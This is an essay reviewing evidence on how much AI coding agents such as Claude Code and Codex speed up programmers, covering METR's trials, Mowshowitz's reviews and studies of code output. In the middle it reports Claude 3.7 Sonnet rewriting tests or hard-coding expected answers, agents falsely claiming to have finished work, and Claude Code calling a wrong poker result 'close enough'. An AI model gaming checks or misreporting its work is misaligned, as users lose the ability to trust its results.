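Mowshowitz also concluded from the trial that people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their coding "cannot be trusted, in general". METR reached a similar conclusion and became more pessimistic about proposals to survey AI companies' employees to track how much AI was accelerating AI research.

Yet in the same post Mowshowitz wrote that he still considered AI "a vast productivity enhancer for most coders". He called the result a meaningful update, but it had not changed his estimate of the normal case by much. Much of the evidence for coding tools in 2025 came from programmers' own reports that they had become faster, and he had just agreed to discount such reports, so his view needed other support.

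Developers in the trial forecast the benefit of AI for every task, and on the tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, it did not slow them down. They had some idea of which tasks suited AI, even though they greatly overestimated how much it would help. Becker and colleagues also wrote that their results were consistent with substantial speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Most programmers are not long-standing maintainers of million-line open-source projects, so Mowshowitz had good reason not to apply the 19% slowdown to everyone.

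Earlier experiments had measured gains without relying on anyone's impressions. Sida Peng and colleagues found that developers with AI built a basic web server 56% faster. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues ran field experiments at companies and found a 26% increase in completed tasks, with larger gains for less experienced developers. Newman, whose analysis Mowshowitz called excellent, cited the 26% figure as a sign that the setting mattered. But he noted that those developers defined their tasks after learning whether they would have AI, so they could have divided the same work into more tasks.

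These studies make it likely that AI helped many programmers, but they are poor support for the word "vast". The largest gain comes from a small exercise that probably resembles code the model saw in training. If the 26% increase was real, it means about 21% less time per task (1/1.26 ≈ 0.79). Newman also relayed a much smaller estimate from a paper he had not read, in which one measure of productivity rose by only 2.4% when AI went from writing none of a company's code to writing 30%. Mowshowitz thought newer models were a substantial improvement on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and that Claude Code had become a better main tool than Cursor. The trial could not test either claim. Both were plausible, but in July 2025 the evidence was mostly user reports.

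### The second trial

Mowshowitz wanted METR to repeat the study with people who had worked full time with AI coding tools for at least a few weeks, ideally on other kinds of projects as well. He thought such a group "should not be too hard to find". METR started a second trial in August 2025. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they didn't trust the trial's results.

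The new trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% among the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% among the new ones (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

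These figures do not seem to fit Mowshowitz's explanation well. If mature projects are close to the worst case for AI, developers recruited partly from newer and smaller projects should have gained more than the returning group, but their estimated gain was smaller. The intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance. The returning developers had practice from the first trial, which fits the argument about experience, but the tools had also improved since then and six of the original 16 developers did not return.

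The bigger problem was who took part and which tasks they submitted. METR (2026) reported that more developers were refusing to do half their work without AI. One compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

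These are selection effects, distortions that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on two-thirds of a developer's tasks and 50% on the remaining third, and that all the tasks would take equally long without it. The true saving is 20%, but if the developer submits only the first kind of task, the measured saving will be 5%.

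Other problems arose after METR assigned the tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Some ran several coding agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long each task took.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the benefit for these developers and that AI had probably become more helpful since early 2025. It relied partly on conversations with participants, a position similar to Mowshowitz's the previous July. The developers' refusals to work without AI are better evidence than the conversations, because these developers gave up paid work on tasks of their own choosing. But people may refuse because AI makes the work easier, even if it doesn't make it faster. After the first trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor even though AI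 had slowed them down.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) tried to gauge how much selection might matter. The speedup was 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who seemed to benefit most. TFD then assumed that half of the relevant work was missing and that the missing work resembled these favorable cases, which raised the overall speedup to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favor a high figure, so the 20% is not a corrected estimate. A much larger average speedup would require the missing tasks to differ sharply from anything in the data.

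Mowshowitz covered the second trial briefly in *AI #157*, his weekly roundup from late February 2026. He wrote that the original slowdown study was "now obsolete" and that the first trial's participants now had an 18% speedup. He mentioned that the new participants had gained less and that METR had not paid enough, but gave no confidence intervals. He added that the tools had since gone through two more cycles, so the speedup must have grown.

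Mowshowitz was right that the 19% slowdown no longer described current tools. However, METR had called its new data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the change, and his summary makes the reversal sound much better established than it was. The result about self-reports still applied, and METR repeated its warning about them in its February post.

METR has since tried other ways to measure the benefit. In May 2026 it published a survey of 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR gave reasons to doubt that the effect was so large. In November it tested a design in which nobody had to work without AI, which avoided the refusals that spoiled the second trial. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make the same training script run faster, using either Claude Opus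 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because the study compares one model with another on a single task, it cannot show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

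## Claude Code and Codex, and what they did for real work

When METR published the results of its first trial in July 2025, Mowshowitz already preferred Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to Cursor. OpenAI had released a competitor, Codex, in May. By January 2026 he was using Claude Code for most of his programming and had mostly stopped looking at the code it wrote.

### How a coding agent works

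A language model only produces text, so a coding agent combines a model with a program that carries out the actions the model requests. Suppose a user writes that invoices show the wrong date. The model requests a search for the code that handles dates, and the program runs the search and returns the results. The model then requests a change to one file and a run of the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as intended. If a test fails, the program sends the error message back to the model, which requests another change. This continues until the tests pass, the model stops without a fix, or the user interrupts.

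Tests let the agent find its own mistakes. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that giving the agent a way to check its work makes the result two to three times better. But code can pass its tests without solving the problem. In *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, Mowshowitz quoted Anthropic's warning that, after several failed attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that returned the answers the tests expected, or changed the tests.

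An agent that can run any command can also delete files or send out private data, so Claude Code asks for permission to run commands. Users can approve some commands in advance or turn the requests off, but it can be hard to tell which commands are safe. One of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out that *find*, a command for locating files, can also run any other command, so approving it means approving every command.

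The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, Claude Code condenses the conversation and loses some details. Users therefore keep standing instructions in a project file, such as which tests to run and which conventions to follow. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and Codex reads AGENTS.md. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counted about 870,000 public CLAUDE.md files and 1.1 million AGENTS.md files on the code-sharing site GitHub.

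Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) introduced Claude Code in February as a limited preview. It ran in the terminal, the window where programmers type commands, and worked directly on the files on the user's computer. Codex instead worked in the cloud. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) explains that each task ran in an isolated environment with its own copy of the project, usually for 1 to 30 minutes. A user could start many tasks at once and review the results later. Codex could turn each result into a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can check before merging it. At launch, it had no internet access during a task, and the user could not correct it partway through.

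This difference soon blurred. OpenAI already had a separate open-source terminal agent, Codex CLI, and expected the two ways of working to merge. Late in 2025, Willison wrote of the "now standard terminal coding agent pattern" and listed Claude Code and Codex CLI among half a dozen examples.

### Mowshowitz's verdicts during 2025

In February, Mowshowitz recommended Claude 3.7 as the first choice for coding but said little about Claude Code except that it "looks good". He had joined the waitlist and wasn't sure he should be comfortable giving it so much access to his computer. He passed on advice from Catherine Olsson, who used Claude Code at Anthropic. She kept a file of its recurring mistakes so that she could warn it about them in a new session. Mowshowitz, who called himself a "terrible coder", strongly endorsed this. Olsson also described the risk that she would "climb up where I can't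 get down". When she used Claude Code to write Rust, a programming language she did not know, the first few changes went well, but then Claude became confused and she had to slow down and learn what was going on.

Mowshowitz reviewed Codex in May in *The Codex of Ultimate Vibing*. Early users liked the model and being able to run many tasks in parallel. One said Codex took 12 minutes to move an old project to current versions of Python and Django, a job that usually takes weeks, and left only a few small problems to fix. But they also found Codex slower and less polished than its rivals, and it needed more supervision. Mowshowitz concluded that it was an "AI coding agent for advanced power users", though he thought OpenAI had solved the hard part and could easily fix the rest.

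These were first impressions, and Mowshowitz warned that OpenAI was amplifying the positive ones. A reader added that one of the most enthusiastic reviews in the post came from an account known for hyping OpenAI.

Mowshowitz was more worried about agents that claim to have finished work they haven't done. OpenAI trained Codex to admit when it could not complete a task, which raised the rate of correct admissions in OpenAI's tests from 15% to 85%. He called this a big help but said "85% really isn't 99%". Codex was designed for running tasks in parallel, and a user running ten at once has less time to check each one, so false reports of success are especially harmful.

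He also argued that the $200 monthly subscription was cheap for a professional. For a programmer who costs $150,000 a year, the subscription adds 1.6%, so a 2% productivity gain would cover it. This argument holds if the gain is real and goes to whoever pays for the subscription.

Later that month, in *Claude 4 You*, Mowshowitz judged Claude Opus 4 "probably the best model available today" for people who did not care about price or speed. Anthropic was advertising that it could work on its own for several hours. He replied that a model should be judged by how much it accomplished and get no credit for working slowly. One user he quoted had spent four and a half hours with Claude Code, forgotten to eat dinner, and added 3,436 lines of code for $12.36. Mowshowitz thought this was very cheap. The user's figures don't show whether the code was any good.

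Opinion about the best coding agent changed quickly in the autumn. When OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex in September, Latent.Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding* (2025) described a shift away from Anthropic, which had led in coding for over a year. In November, Google's Gemini 3 became the favorite. In December, Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's next model in *Claude Opus 4.5 Is the Best Model Available*. He later wrote in *Claude Codes 3* that people had taken a month to notice that Anthropic was ahead.

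### "Claude Codes"

In January 2026, Mowshowitz reviewed the state of coding agents in *Claude Codes*. He wrote that Claude Code with Opus 4.5 was "for now, special", and that almost none of the excitement was about Codex. He also reported on two of his own projects, one working and one not.

The first was a browser extension for publishing his newsletter. It builds a table of contents, cleans up links, and copies each post to WordPress and Twitter in the right format. He had built part of it in Cursor with earlier models, but he had to read and fix a lot of code by hand, and he got stuck when he tried to add more. He got stuck again with Gemini 3 in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. With Claude Code and Opus 4.5, new features usually worked on the first or second try. He estimated that the extension saved him about 10 minutes a day, and it was the only reason he could post his articles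 to Twitter.

Moving posts between platforms is the same kind of chore that ChatGPT agent failed at in July. That agent tried to fix the formatting itself, and would have had to repeat the work for every post. Claude Code wrote a program that fixes the formatting the same way each time, so Mowshowitz only had to get the program right once.

Saving 10 minutes a day over 250 working days comes to about 42 hours, so the extension saves more time than it takes within a year if building and maintaining it requires less than about a week of full-time work. METR's trial gives reason to doubt self-reports like this one, but formatting posts is a routine chore, and Mowshowitz knew well how long it took. The gain is also modest compared with the reports he quoted from other users, which he called "off the charts".

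In the second project, he tried to rebuild Aikido, his old system for estimating each side's chances in sports betting. Claude Code was very good at finding and downloading data, and it quickly produced something that partly worked. Then enough went wrong that he had what he called his "no you can't straight up vibe code this one" moment. Vibe coding means describing what you want and accepting the code without studying it. He thought betting was too competitive and too sensitive to mistakes for that. He planned to find the original program on an old computer and have Claude start from there.

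Mistakes are easier to notice in the extension than in a betting model. If the extension formats a heading wrongly, Mowshowitz sees it the same day, but a slightly wrong betting model can lose money while its predictions look reasonable.

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who spent his doctorate building poker programs, had a similar problem. He used Codex and Claude Code to write a program that calculates strategy for the last round of betting in poker. He then asked Claude Code for the expected result of always folding after putting $100 in the pot. A player who does this loses exactly $100, but Claude Code gave a loss of $93 and told him that was close enough. The program did not properly account for the fact that two players cannot hold the same card, which the agent acknowledged only after Brown suggested it. Codex made different mistakes, though its optimized version ran six times faster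 than Claude Code's.

Brown said the agents let him work much faster, but he didn't think many other people could have built the program with them. He had the expertise to know which question to ask and what the answer should be. This seriously undermines the idea that anyone can now produce reliable software, at least where mistakes are hard to see.

Other reports in the post were more impressive. Jaana Dogan, an engineer at Google, gave Claude Code a description of a problem, and in an hour it generated what her team had built over the previous year. However, she could describe the problem well partly because the team had spent a year on it. She also said people at Google had disagreed about which approach to take, and writing code faster doesn't settle such disagreements.

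Mowshowitz admitted that Claude Code was still "net negative for my observed output", because he was spending so much time organizing his files and setting up the tool. He expected this to change. The writer Nabeel Qureshi was skeptical of much of this work, writing that organizing folders or having a model go through notes feels like doing something but is "not actually producing anything valuable". Mowshowitz replied that it was at least good practice. In *Claude Codes 3* he moved closer to Qureshi's view, warning readers not to spend too long improving their setup "without actually working on useful things".

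One reader who had used Claude Code for more than a week was less convinced than Mowshowitz. The reader was sure that asking Opus 4.5 questions saved time, but not that letting Claude Code write the program did. It kept adding unnecessary functions and leaving failed fixes in the code, which someone had to clean up. The reader put its real time horizon at "20 minutes, maybe", while METR's estimate for the model was almost five hours. Another reader usually rewrote the agent's code at half the length. In both cases, simplifying the code took up some of the time the agent had saved.

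### What the output data show

Most of these reports are about how long a task took. Researchers usually count code changes to find out whether faster work leads to more output.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The developers first used Cursor, but Claude Code quickly became dominant. The table compares early levels with those at the end of the study.

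| | Early level | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI. They subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised the number of pull requests by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods, which average over the whole period after adoption, gave 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. Those methods probably understate the effect, because they count the steep rise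 of early 2026 as an effect of the time period instead of AI.

The increase was about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew over the following months. This fits Emmett Shear's argument that METR had tested people who were still learning. But it may also be that productive developers use AI more. The gain was larger in newer projects (44%) than in those from before 2022, where it was 12% and not statistically significant. That fits the slowdown METR found among developers working on mature projects.

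Splitting work into smaller pieces does not explain the increase, because pull requests got larger. Reverted changes per developer rose by about 40%, but total changes grew even faster, so the share that developers later reverted did not rise. Revert counts also exclude bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

Reviewers could not keep up with the additional code. Applying the shares in the table to the totals gives about eight pull requests per developer per month with a written human comment at first, and about nine by the end. Nearly all the additional code was therefore merged without one. Public projects have the same problem. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest.

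The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. At that price, Mowshowitz's programmer earning $150,000 would need to be about 7% more productive to cover the cost, instead of 2%. A 46% productivity gain would easily cover it, but the 46% is an increase in pull requests, which may be worth less than they used to be.

The data cannot show whether Opus 4.5 was the turning point Mowshowitz described. A paper by He and colleagues cites Mowshowitz's December review among several that treated the model as a big advance, and the share of pull requests the company labeled as AI-written rose fastest after its release. But when the researchers tested a made-up release date in August 2025, they found a jump just as large. Mowshowitz's own comparison also can't isolate the model's effect, because he changed tools at the same time and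 had more practice by then.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied how three generations of AI tools affected both the code written and the software released by more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan, this led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. IT Brew reported an even larger gap for lines of code, which interactive agents raised by 741%, while pull requests rose by 65% and releases by 20%.

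The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favor is that people still have to do the other work a release requires, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that AI is a poor replacement for the human part. In the standard economic formula, with the two weighted equally for illustration, output is:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

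Here A is AI effort and H is human effort, both starting at 1. The exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If A rises to 2.8 while H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%, and even unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26%. To get much more out of coding agents, companies would also have to speed up the human work or need less of it. The company that He and colleagues studied reduced the human work it needed by letting AI review code.

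Counts of activity can also mislead about individual projects. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no reliable jump in commits when open-source projects adopted AI, and average monthly commits later fell from 19.2 to 7.7. Developers may adopt AI during busy periods that would have ended anyway, so the drop is weak evidence that AI slowed the projects down. Developers may also have spread their additional work over more projects, which would fit the 50% increase that Demirer and colleagues found.

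Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. This is fairly strong evidence against a boom in useful public software by early 2026, although people have limited time for apps, and a better app can be worth more without being used more.

Marketplaces also leave out software that people write for themselves. Mowshowitz's extension saves one person time and would not appear in any count of app usage. The programmer Aaron Boodman, whom Willison quoted in October 2025, said Claude made him perhaps 15–20% faster at work he was an expert in. He valued it more for projects he "just wouldn't have done at all" without it. Trials like METR's, which time people on tasks they already planned to do, exclude such projects.
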